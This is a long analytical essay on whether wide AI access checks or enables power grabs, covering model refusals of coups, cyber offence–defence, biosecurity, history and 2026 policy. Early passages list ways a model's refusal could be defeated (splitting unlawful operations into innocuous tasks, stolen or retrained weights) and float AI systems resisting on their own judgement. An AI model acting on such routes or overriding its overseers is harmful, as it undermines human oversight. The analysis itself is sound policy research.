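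Models that all make the same choice are safer than independent ones if a ruler needs only one of them, but more dangerous if the ruler needs them all. Suppose five companies sell models and each model has a 90% chance of refusing an unlawful order. If one willing model is enough, the ruler has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding one when the models decide independently, but only a 10% chance when they always make the same choice. If the ruler needs all five, perhaps because each controls part of the army, the chance is one in 100,000 when they decide independently and still 10% when they always make the same choice.

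AI makes it easier for a ruler to succeed with only one willing helper, because an obedient model, unlike an obedient soldier, can be copied as many times as the available chips allow. Open weights make such a model easier to obtain, since a skilled user can train it not to refuse. Refusals by closed models would then protect people mainly to the extent that those models were better than any the ruler could download and alter.

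If it were widely known that AI systems would refuse to help with a coup, that might also deter people from attempting one. If Singh is right that coups depend on expectations, soldiers who know that the army's AI systems will not cooperate have less reason to join the plotters. But Davidson's example of the passive 90% suggests that refusing is not always enough. Systems that only decline to act would leave a small, disloyal minority unopposed. They could instead fight back on their own judgement, but that would create a new danger if they misread the situation.

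Customers of a hosted Claude model cannot train the refusal out, but Anthropic can change it in any new version. Anthropic's constitution also applies only to its general-access models. Employees who control the training could secretly try to weaken the refusal, and anyone who stole the weights could train it out. People could also deceive the model, for example by splitting an unlawful operation into tasks that look harmless, and a trick that worked on one copy would probably work on all of them. The model might also refuse people it should help, such as citizens organising an illegal strike against a dictator.

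Outsiders could test each new version of Claude with the same set of invented power grabs and publish how often it refused. These tests would probably show if Claude had become less likely to refuse in general, but they would probably miss an exception for one person, for the same reason that questions rarely reveal a hidden instruction. Claude's refusal would be a stronger safeguard if changing it required the agreement of several bodies that do not answer to the same executive or president, and if those bodies could examine the training as well as the finished model.

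### Measuring what people do

To find out how independent users are, researchers would have to observe them making decisions in which they have something to lose. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments with a browser extension that alters what a chatbot shows its users. Researchers could adapt this idea to a political game with real money, in which volunteers run councils, newspapers, courts and unions for several weeks. At some point a player would try to take over, for example by postponing an election or ignoring a court. The others could publish the evidence, refuse an order, go on strike or do nothing, and resisting would cost them part of their winnings.

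The researchers would randomly assign volunteers to have no AI, the same model as everyone else, one of five models, or an open model that their organisation could retrain. They would compare how closely correlated people's actions were in each group, and how often nobody resisted. They would need to detect very small correlations, because at a correlation of 0.01, a million people's judgements are equivalent to only 100 independent ones. With 100 separate takeover attempts and 50 people facing each, they could measure such a correlation to within about 0.004.

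In some of the games, the shared model would quietly advise everyone to wait, and in others it would stop working on the day of the takeover. The volunteers would have to agree beforehand that they might be deceived, and they would learn the truth afterwards. If users of one model resisted as often and as independently as people without AI, even when the model gave bad advice or failed, we would have good reason to count them as separate checks. If the bad advice raised the correlation between their actions by 0.1, a million users would count as at most ten independent checks. And if most of them could not organise without the model, they would stay independent only as long as someone else kept the model running.

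## Whether defenders can keep up when attackers have the same tools

Independent users also have to be safe from one another. Some people with powerful AI will use it to attack others, and supporters and critics of wide access disagree most about what happens then. The outcome depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how many resources it takes to attack compared with how many it takes to protect against the attack. If the same tools help defenders enough, attacks remain a nuisance that societies can live with, and nobody needs Bostrom's system for watching everyone. If they help attackers more, each stronger open model adds to the demand for central control.

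Attackers can have a greater advantage over defenders in some fields than in others. This makes wide access harder to argue for, because a single model can hack, advise on pathogens and draft letters, and a government that fears its use in one field may ban its release altogether.

### Buterin's programme

Buterin set out his programme, d/acc, in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin distrusts plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme power and hoping it behaves well. He would rather speed up technologies that make everyone harder to attack, especially those that work without a large central authority.

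Buterin claims that, historically, freedom has done better where defence is easy. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes his main example, Switzerland, which is hard to invade but easy to trade with. Island states have the same combination. Conversely, Buterin thinks modern transport removed a limit on central power and so helped produce the totalitarian empires of the 1940s.

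He also draws on a small experiment in funding projects on Ethereum. In one round, he let donors pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, and many people hated it. He concluded that groups find it very hard to decide whom to penalise, which is why even democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board. If people can protect themselves, a society has fewer of these decisions to make.

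The Swiss example is suggestive, but Afghanistan is also mountainous and hard to conquer. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) offers broader reassurance, based partly on a graph that shows no long-run trend in death rates from conflict. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Attacking with nuclear weapons, for example, is far easier than defending against them. Yet nobody has used one in war since 1945, largely because the victim could retaliate, and the threat of retaliation deters only attackers who have something to lose.

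Nielsen notes that Buterin says the pursuit of profit alone will not produce the right technologies, but does not specify what would. Safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit whether or not they pay.

### What happens when both sides do more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance between offence and defence can depend on how much both sides invest. People often describe it as a fixed ratio, but an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence may need more or less than $6 million to overcome $2 million. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, so extending it along the whole border much more than doubles the protection. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany took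 advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

They apply the same reasoning to "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, independently, and repairs them all. The attacker can then expect to have

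*S* = *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*

flaws left to use. If better tools help both sides equally, so that each finds *x* flaws, this becomes *S* = *x* − *x*²/*N*. For a program with 100 flaws, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Giving everyone better tools helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws at low levels of effort. It helps the defender later, once the defender has found most of the flaws and the attacker has few left to discover.

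Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than human searchers do, which would favour the defender from the start. Similarity between models helps here because the defender can fix a flaw that both sides find, although it makes the models' users a weaker check on power when the models share mistakes.

The formula leaves out repair. Suppose defenders repair only a share *f* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The attacker then has *x* − *fx*²/*N* flaws, which is highest when *x* = *N*/(2*f*). If *f* is 0.8, the attacker's total peaks at about 31 flaws and falls to 20 once both sides find everything. If *f* is one half or less, better tools keep helping the attacker until there is nothing left to find. This makes the backlog of unrepaired flaws from Project Glasswing more worrying than the number of flaws it found. The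 formula also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add as they write code every day.

For some weapons, equal growth in attack and defense may never reach the stage where it favors the defender. If a ship's defensive missiles each miss a tenth of the time, and every attacking missile that gets through hits the ship, ten attacking missiles against ten defensive ones produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten. The ship could launch far more defensive missiles at once only if they did not get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate and each stop several attackers, but they call this far from certain. Whether they do could matter a great deal to a small country facing a consolidator's drones.

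### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024 but left them unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. This year, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help build working attacks. The team reported the pair of flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language. The foundation spent months getting repairs to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on October 21.

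Word of the flaw leaked early, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026), and many people feared that attackers with AI would outpace the repairs. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17. *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* (Eadicicco and Ziady, 2026) describes governments and companies around the world racing to protect their systems when the repairs came out. Government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026), and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs.

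The expected wave of break-ins did not come. By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials agreed that none had yet succeeded, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

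More serious reports followed within days. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) cites one security firm that had seen at least six successful attacks and another that described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government. The campaign used AI and hit about two dozen targets, according to *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026). *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the flaws might affect over 22.6 million exposed systems, so the campaign reached roughly one in a million of them.

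Criminals who want to break into as many websites as possible failed to do so in October. Whittaker attributes this to the early, private repairs but also to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. He warns that many servers remain unrepaired. *PHP2Shell*, a newsletter article by Popular AI (2026), says AI also helped defenders test the repairs.

The result was less comforting for anyone worried about a consolidator, because a consolidator would care more about a few important machines than about millions of ordinary ones. A well-equipped attacker got into some of the important ones despite a worldwide effort to stop it. The case is also weak evidence about open weights. The researchers who reported the flaws had used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web, and the defence relied on secrecy and on choosing who would get the repairs first, which is closer to Project Glasswing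 than to giving everyone the same tools.

Much of the disruption came from the defenders' own precautions. Irei asks whether they overreacted, which is hard to judge because the shutdowns may have prevented some of the attacks. But if every serious discovery made governments and banks disconnect themselves, attackers could cause a lot of damage without breaking into anything.

The episode also supports Nielsen's point about public goods. The PHP Foundation's director told Reuters that it had one full-time staff member. Whittaker adds that it receives more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies do not pay in proportion to their use. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May, though, that it had won a grant for a security team. Paying a few more people at organisations like this might do more to raise the share of flaws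 that defenders repair in time than another advance in finding flaws would.

### Proving that software is safe

Testing a program shows only that it worked on the inputs someone tried. Formal verification instead proves, step by step, that a program has a certain property on every input the proof covers. A small, ordinary program called a proof checker confirms each step, so users do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

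The main difficulty in formally verifying software has always been the labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. On October 22, Anthropic announced that, in a joint project with the company Theorem, Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs it found.

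In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a proof can cover an entire class of flaws without anyone having to find each one. Unlike most other defences, it also can't be defeated by a more capable attacker. If a proof correctly rules out a certain kind of crash, it rules it out for next year's models too. A small country could therefore download a verified library and, within the limits of the proof, be as safe from the leading developer's AI as from a much weaker one. This would make a lag of several months much less dangerous.

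These proofs have considerable limits. For example, they show that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, but only if the programs do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size. An error in the stated property would leave a weakness that the checker could not detect. A proof about a library also cannot stop an employee from giving away a password. And 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software in use, much of which is old and unmaintained. Still, if the cost of verification keeps falling, software is the field where shared tools are most likely to favour defenders in the end.

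### Why biology is harder

AI could help design a vaccine as quickly as it helps someone plan an attack, but people would still have to test the vaccine, make billions of doses and inject them. Attackers also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, but they may need to succeed only once, because a pathogen can spread by itself.

In a hypothetical outbreak that starts with one person and doubles every four days, there are about 34 million infections after 100 days. If masks and clean air lengthen the doubling time to eight days, there are about 5,800. Defences that work against any airborne pathogen are especially valuable because people can install them before they know which pathogen they face. They do not have to be perfect to end an outbreak. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once defences prevent more than two-thirds of infections.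 If each would infect ten, defences must prevent more than 90%.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but this suggests that biology could also reach a stage where defence wins. That would require refitting buildings and stockpiling equipment in most of the world, which can't be distributed like software. Air filters fit d/acc well because they protect people without surveillance.

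The record of past bioterrorism is somewhat reassuring. In Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents, the median non-state attack killed nobody, though Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that the list leaves out plotters whom the authorities caught before they released anything. He adds that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax, ricin and botulinum, do not scale up to mass killing. These failures probably reflect practical obstacles that a chatbot's advice only partly removes.

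However, a median barely reflects rare, very large events. If 99 attacks killed nobody and the hundredth killed ten million people, the median would still be zero, while the average would be 100,000. A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if every attack had a 3% chance of becoming a catastrophe, 100 attacks would pass without one about 5% of the time. The people on the list also did not have this year's AI.

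Some controls would be far less intrusive than watching everyone. For example, Toner supports screening orders for synthetic DNA, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls for stricter screening. Screening burdens a limited number of suppliers and leaves most AI users alone, but it fails if attackers can find a supplier who does not check.

### Making open models safer before release

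If society's defences are not ready, developers could try to release models that are less useful to attackers. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little once people can download it. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models from which users have removed all the safeguards, and that users need little skill or money to remove them.

Developers can at least test what an altered model could do. Before releasing GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks and tested it. The company concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available and published the weights. Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for this comparison shifts with each release. If each model may be 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth after the first would be 2.6 times as dangerous as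 the first, even though every one passed. They also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

A more ambitious approach is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material, or to erase it afterwards, which researchers call machine unlearning. Critics say that unlearning and related methods weaken useful abilities or that determined users can reverse them.

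Moonshot tried the first approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, according to The Next Web, by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement, and the model Moonshot published was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

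The likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on a general understanding of software. A model that can repair a program can usually find ways it might fail, and removing that ability would hurt defenders as well. Filtering might work better in biology, because dangerous work there may depend more on specialised knowledge that ordinary users don't need. But anyone who has the filtered texts could train the model on them, so filtering would mostly stop people who lack the money, skill or patience to do that.

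Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggest that the weights of some might go only to verified users. Those restricted models would no longer be open in the sense that matters to Buterin, and someone would have to decide who counts as verified.

### The verdict in each field

In software, defenders with the same tools as attackers can probably keep up wherever someone has the time and money to install fixes, though neglected systems may get much less safe first. A useful measure would be the share of serious flaws that defenders fix before the first attack. By the formula above, a share that stayed below half would be a bad sign for wide access.

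Researchers could also estimate how many flaws remain with a method biologists use to count fish. If one team finds 200 flaws in a program, another finds 150, and 30 are on both lists, the program probably has about 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000 flaws, most of which neither team has found. If 120 were on both lists, the estimate would be only 250, and the teams would have found nearly all of them. The teams would need quite different methods, because two similar models might find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which would make the program look safer than it was.

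There is not yet enough evidence to say whether defenders can keep up with attackers in drone warfare. Armies could test attacking and defending swarms of equal size against each other, then enlarge both. If the number of attackers that got through eventually began to fall as the swarms grew, smaller countries would have reason to hope that mass production could protect them.

Biology currently favours attackers who can overcome the practical obstacles, and it is the field most likely to make governments demand central control. This judgement should change if testers repeatedly fail to buy dangerous DNA anywhere in the world, if ordinary buildings can stop most airborne infection, or if months of skilled retraining fail to restore an open model's knowledge of dangerous biology after it has been removed. An AI-assisted biological attack that killed many more people than earlier ones would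 strongly support this judgement, even if it fell far short of a pandemic.

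## What history shows about cheap weapons, disorder and strongmen

Supporters of wide access argue from history that cheap weapons spread power, as Orwell thought the rifle had done, while critics argue that disorder brings strongmen to power. Each claim fits some cases and not others, because the outcome depends heavily on who is ready to use the weapons or exploit the fear that disorder creates.

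### Guns and the growth of states

Gunpowder at first helped kings more than their subjects. Siege guns were expensive and needed specialist gunners, carts, draught animals and a lot of powder. In 1449 and 1450, artillery helped the French king retake Normandy from the English. Nobles could no longer rely on castle walls to protect them when they defied their king. Many historians therefore link artillery to stronger central states in Europe and to the Ottoman and Mughal empires.

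By the early 16th century, Italian engineers were building low, thick fortresses with angled bastions that could withstand bombardment for months. These fortresses help explain why no ruler conquered all of Europe. But they were also expensive, and besieging one took a large army, so a ruler needed steady tax revenue to hold or take one.

The sociologist Charles Tilly built a general theory on this need for money. Rulers who wanted to fight had to hire officials to collect taxes. The officials and soldiers then helped them disarm rivals at home and collect more, which let them fight more wars. By his count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Handguns and muskets spread across the continent during the same centuries, so cheap firearms did not keep most of those units independent. But Tilly also thought that rulers had to bargain with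 the people they taxed, and that these bargains helped produce parliaments and legal rights. The number of independent states can therefore fall while ordinary people gain power within the states that survive.

In Japan, the spread of guns did not prevent one family from ruling for centuries. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, when rival lords were fighting over the country, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. The lords who could train and supply thousands of gunners defeated the others. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had almost finished uniting Japan, ordered farmers to hand over their swords, spears and firearms. The Tokugawa family took power soon after his death and ruled for more than 250 years.

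### Mass armies

Muskets were cheap, but they were inaccurate and slow to reload, so soldiers had to fire together to be effective. This took long drilling and many officers. Enormous armies came much later. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) use data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and attribute these armies to the railways of the 19th century, which made it possible to move and feed so many men. They find little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in the level of mobilisation. In the late 20th century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made mass armies less attractive again.

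Conscript armies gave rulers a reason to treat people better. The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue this in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). They date the change to the late 18th century, when states began to replace mercenaries with conscripts. Elites needed the population to accept fighting and hardship, so they provided more public goods and took less for themselves. Elites also tried to make their populations more alike, which harmed minorities.

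The two papers emphasise different dates, but together they suggest that people gained influence because the state needed large numbers of them, and that this need depended on railways as well as guns. That is closer to Drago and Laine's argument about usefulness than to Orwell's about rifles. If so, people could lose that influence while still owning guns.

Rifles did help some people fight without a state behind them. In the South African War of 1899 to 1902, Britain needed about 450,000 troops to defeat a much smaller number of Boers, and its army burned farms and moved civilians into camps where tens of thousands died. Although the Boers lost, their rifles made conquest far harder. That could save a small country whose attacker has other enemies to worry about, but it would help less against a dominant institution with no other enemies.

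### What decides who gains from a weapon

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which the Foreign Policy Research Institute summarises, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that adopting a new way of fighting takes both the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change how an organisation recruits, trains and operates. States that cannot afford an innovation may look for allies instead. An innovation that requires great upheaval will spread to fewer states, even among those that can afford it.

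Horowitz uses suicide bombing as his test case for a method that costs little money but disrupts the organisation that adopts it. He expects older groups to resist it more than young ones, because he treats age as a sign of rigidity. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argue that a group's size would be a better measure. The dispute has little bearing on the importance of money, but it weakens the evidence on organisation for small groups, which matter a great deal in the debate about AI.

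The table applies these ideas to the earlier examples, with training and supply added.

| Way of fighting | Unit cost | Training | Organisation | Supply | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siege artillery, 15th century | High | Specialist gunners | Royal artillery train | Powder, shot, carts and animals | Rich rulers |
| Musket infantry, 17th and 18th centuries | Low | Long drill | Regiments with many officers | Powder, food and pay | States with regular taxes |
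| Guerrillas with rifles, around 1900 | Low | Skill in shooting | Small bands | Smuggled or captured cartridges | Defenders in difficult country |
| Conscripts moved by rail | Low per soldier, enormous in total | Months for each recruit | National conscription | Railways and factories | Industrial states and, to some extent, their citizens |

Three of the four used cheap guns, so unit cost alone predicts little. Rifles helped the weak most when small bands could learn to use them, organise themselves and find their own ammunition.

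A downloaded AI model resembles the rifle in most of these respects. Copying it costs almost nothing, it can teach its user, and a newspaper or a small union can use it without becoming an army. Supply is the exception, because chips and new models come from a few companies. Organisation is harder to judge. If Horowitz is right, young groups may adapt to AI faster than old ministries, which would help attackers as well as independent actors. But AI might later do much of the organising, and large states would then lose one of their main disadvantages.

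### Emergencies and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%.

Lührmann and Rooney explained the method of the earlier edition in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They took their measure of democracy from V-Dem, a research institute that combines the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. V-Dem's data contained 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. They matched these with records of declared emergencies and allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

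The 75% increase applies to a low starting risk. If all 60 countries had been democracies for the whole 43 years, 54 cases would mean about two for every 100 years of democracy. The true rate is higher, since many of them became democracies partway through. A yearly risk of 2% would rise to 3.5% under an emergency. But among democracies where an emergency coincided with a significant decline, 86% eventually collapsed.

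Leaders who already want more power also have a reason to declare emergencies, so the decline may cause the emergency. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this by comparing an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five countries gives examples of both. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government made sweeping constitutional changes in its first year, and only later governed under one emergency after another. In Turkey, President Erdoğan's party had been weakening the courts and the press for years when a coup failed in 2016. The government used the emergency that followed as a pretext for mass purges and a new constitution that let Erdoğan rule by decree.

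Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events were associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters were not. This suggests that emergency powers alone are not enough to ruin a democracy. One explanation is that leaders can provoke or exaggerate a plot but cannot cause an earthquake. Another is that a man-made crisis provides an enemy, whom the government can then link to its opponents. Peltz also found less abuse where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

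Emergency powers may give leaders a reason to create danger. Rooney's dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, examined 147 constitutions of democratic states since 1816. To isolate the effect of emergency powers, it used differences in those powers that came from how specific each constitution was, a factor meant to be unrelated to later wars. On this test, strong emergency powers gave leaders an incentive to stir up international conflict.

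### What frightened voters want

Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combined about 325 studies covering more than 400,000 respondents. Terrorism was associated with small but significant increases in hostility to outsiders, conservatism and support for current leaders. The effects were stronger in studies of the United States and Israel, and in studies that surveyed people only once, which cannot reliably show whether an attack changed anyone's mind.

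Later work using better methods gives a mixed picture. *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* (Naegel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) concludes that much of the European evidence for a surge in trust after attacks came from unusual cases, such as the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris in 2015. *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes* (Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, 2022) uses data from an online voting guide. Thousands of British voters a day were already entering their opinions in it when attackers struck near London Bridge in 2017 and 2019. Both attacks increased support for restrictive security policies.

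These results are compatible, since people can want tougher policing without trusting the government more, let alone wanting a dictator. But support for harsh policing can grow even in fairly safe countries. Cutrona, Malone and colleagues (2026) explored this support in *Between Security and Democracy*, using 32 focus groups in Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Uruguay, which have all historically been safe by Latin American standards.

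Democracy can be damaged without a declared emergency. The law review essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers how terrorism might cause such damage through emergency powers, a more repressive state apparatus and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the main dangers are the faster growth of the state and the corrosion of democratic politics. A surveillance agency set up after an AI-assisted attack could do this kind of damage for decades, and a study of declared emergencies alone would not include it.

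### El Salvador

Gangs controlled much of El Salvador for decades. The homicide rate peaked at 105 per 100,000 people in 2015, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; El Salvador* (2026). The rate was already much lower by March 2022. That month, gangs killed 87 people in three days, and the legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party controlled, declared a state of emergency. Juan Pappier told a US congressional commission that the security forces had since reported over 91,000 arrests and that about 90% of the detainees were still awaiting trial (*Statement of Juan Pappier*, 2026). Police officers told Human Rights Watch that they had daily arrest quotas.

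Violence fell sharply, though nobody can be sure how sharply because the government has changed which killings it counts as homicides. Pappier says people across the country consistently report feeling safer. Bukele's approval rating is around 90%, according to ABC News' *El Salvador President Nayib Bukele seeks third term* (2026). In 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits, and he is running for a third term in February's election. Only two opposition candidates had come forward by August, and their parties together had less than 3% of the expected vote, according to Colón and Ramazzini's *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (2026). According to the headline of Europa Press' *El vicepresidente de El Salvador* (2026), the vice-president said in November that the emergency would end when the people wanted it to.

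Bukele could already rule alone when the crackdown began, so the order of events does not fit the apparent pattern of disorder producing a strongman. Meléndez-Sánchez notes in *Future-Proofing Authoritarianism Through Constitutional Means* that Bukele's new majority replaced the judges of the top court and the chief prosecutor on May 1, 2021, almost 11 months before the emergency. He had first won office largely by attacking corruption, after prosecutions of several former leaders had convinced many voters that the whole political system was rotten.

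Meléndez-Sánchez says Bukele did this largely without using crime as a pretext. At least one exception came in February 2020, when Bukele entered the legislature with armed soldiers to demand a loan for his security plan. Still, the crackdown did much more to keep him in power than to put him there. One possible reason is that authoritarian measures can win support by restoring safety where violence is high, as Kuhlen argues in *Why Do Citizens Support Authoritarian Policies?* The 2025 reforms also prepare for a time when Bukele is less popular, by replacing the two-round presidential election with a single round that he could win without a majority.

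Other leaders have found Bukele's methods hard to copy. Meléndez-Sánchez and Vergara (2024), in *The Bukele Model*, argue that his crackdown worked partly because an earlier pact between the gangs and the government had left the gangs unwilling or unable to fight back. Presidents in Honduras, Ecuador and Costa Rica have tried parts of the same policy, but they had not first captured the courts and legislatures, which have limited what they could do.

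### Italy

Italy's crisis lasted much longer. Between 1969 and the early 1980s, far-left and far-right groups killed about 400 people there. A bomb in a Milan bank killed 17 in December 1969, and another killed 85 at Bologna's railway station in August 1980. In 1978 the far-left Red Brigades kidnapped Aldo Moro, a former prime minister, and killed him after 55 days.

In Italy, a 1975 law gave the police wider powers to search and detain people, and about three-quarters of voters chose to keep it in a referendum a month after Moro's death. But the constitution, written after Mussolini's fall, made government decrees lapse after 60 days unless parliament approved them. Governments were coalitions that rarely lasted long, so no leader could replace the constitutional court as Bukele did. The Communist Party, the second-largest in parliament, backed the state against the Red Brigades. Independent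 magistrates led the investigations, and lighter sentences for members who cooperated helped break up the armed groups.

Italy also divided control of its security forces. The national police answered to the interior ministry, and the Carabinieri, a military police force, answered to the defence ministry. Not all of their members were loyal to democracy. Some intelligence officers obstructed inquiries into far-right bombings, and in 1981 investigators found the heads of the intelligence services on the membership list of a secret lodge called P2. Italy may have been lucky that these officers had no popular leader to rally behind. Bukele, by contrast, had popular support and the army's obedience before his state of emergency began.

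Italy's violence was on a much smaller scale than El Salvador's, which seriously weakens the comparison. Political violence in Italy killed about one person in two million each year, while El Salvador's homicide rate at its peak was about 2,000 times as high. Italy's democracy survived more than a decade of terrorism, but we can't conclude from this that its institutions would have survived violence on El Salvador's scale.

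In October 1922, after years of street violence, much of it by Mussolini's own followers, Fascists marched on Rome. Italy's prime minister asked for a state of siege, which would have let the army stop them, but the king refused to sign the decree and made Mussolini prime minister. Declaring an emergency might have saved Italian democracy that week, but a study that covers only what happens after governments declare emergencies leaves out such cases.

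### What carries over to AI

If El Salvador and its neighbours are a guide, an AI-driven disaster would entrench a ruler most in a country where he already controls the courts and prosecutors. In countries where these are still independent, a panic might produce harsh restrictions on AI without ending democracy. This weakens the argument that wide access to AI would lead to central control by causing disorder, though the risk remains in countries that have already lost these checks.

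Most AI-driven disorder would also be man-made, the category that Peltz links to decline. A leader might find it easier to blame someone falsely for a cyberattack than for a shooting, because citizens usually cannot check who was behind a cyberattack. He could attribute it to the opposition or a foreign power, or even arrange it himself.

Bukele's way of winning support would be harder to repeat against anonymous hackers, many of them abroad. His police knew which neighbourhoods the gangs controlled, and his officials could negotiate with their leaders. A president facing hackers could not expect to stop the attacks by arresting 1% of the population, and could not claim to have restored safety if they continued. AI surveillance might change this by finding the attackers, and a government that stopped them when everyone expected it to fail could become very popular.

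The evidence on voters covers only limited harm. One London Bridge attack killed eight people and the other killed two, and nobody can extrapolate from them to how voters would react to an engineered pandemic or a month without electricity.

AI may most change how much strongmen depend on human helpers. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and ordered the army to seize the parliament building. The Israel Democracy Institute credits the public, parliamentary staff and some hesitation in the security forces with stopping him overnight. Obedient AI systems in place of those soldiers might not have hesitated.

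### Rulers who did not last

Past strongmen also grew old, quarrelled with their helpers or lost wars. Mussolini fell after 21 years, when members of his Grand Council turned against him during a disastrous war. Stanford FSI's *Does the Bukele Model Have a Future?* predicts that El Salvador's police state will soon face a reckoning, although Bukele is only 45 and could rule for decades. These cases are good evidence about how people seize and extend power, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could let someone keep it permanently.

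The Tokugawa came closer to permanence than any of the others. They closely controlled gunsmiths, restricted foreign trade and passed power from one generation to the next. Their rule ended in 1868, after American warships had forced Japan to open its ports and rebellious lords had bought modern rifles from foreign dealers. Anyone who controlled the whole world would face no foreign warships or gun dealers.

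## How governments responded to AI security fears in 2026

In 2026 governments had to decide for the first time what to do about AI models that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any person. Some critics of wide access argue that dangerous capabilities lead to centralised control. If so, the governments' decisions should show some sign of it. The United States is the most useful test because most of the leading developers are American and President Trump had promised to free them from regulation.

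### The June order

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. By late May, the White House had drafted an executive order and invited AI executives to the signing, but abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The draft requested 90 days' access to developers' new models before release. On June 2, Trump signed a nearly identical order that requests up to 30 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware).

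*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government early access to such a model and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer.

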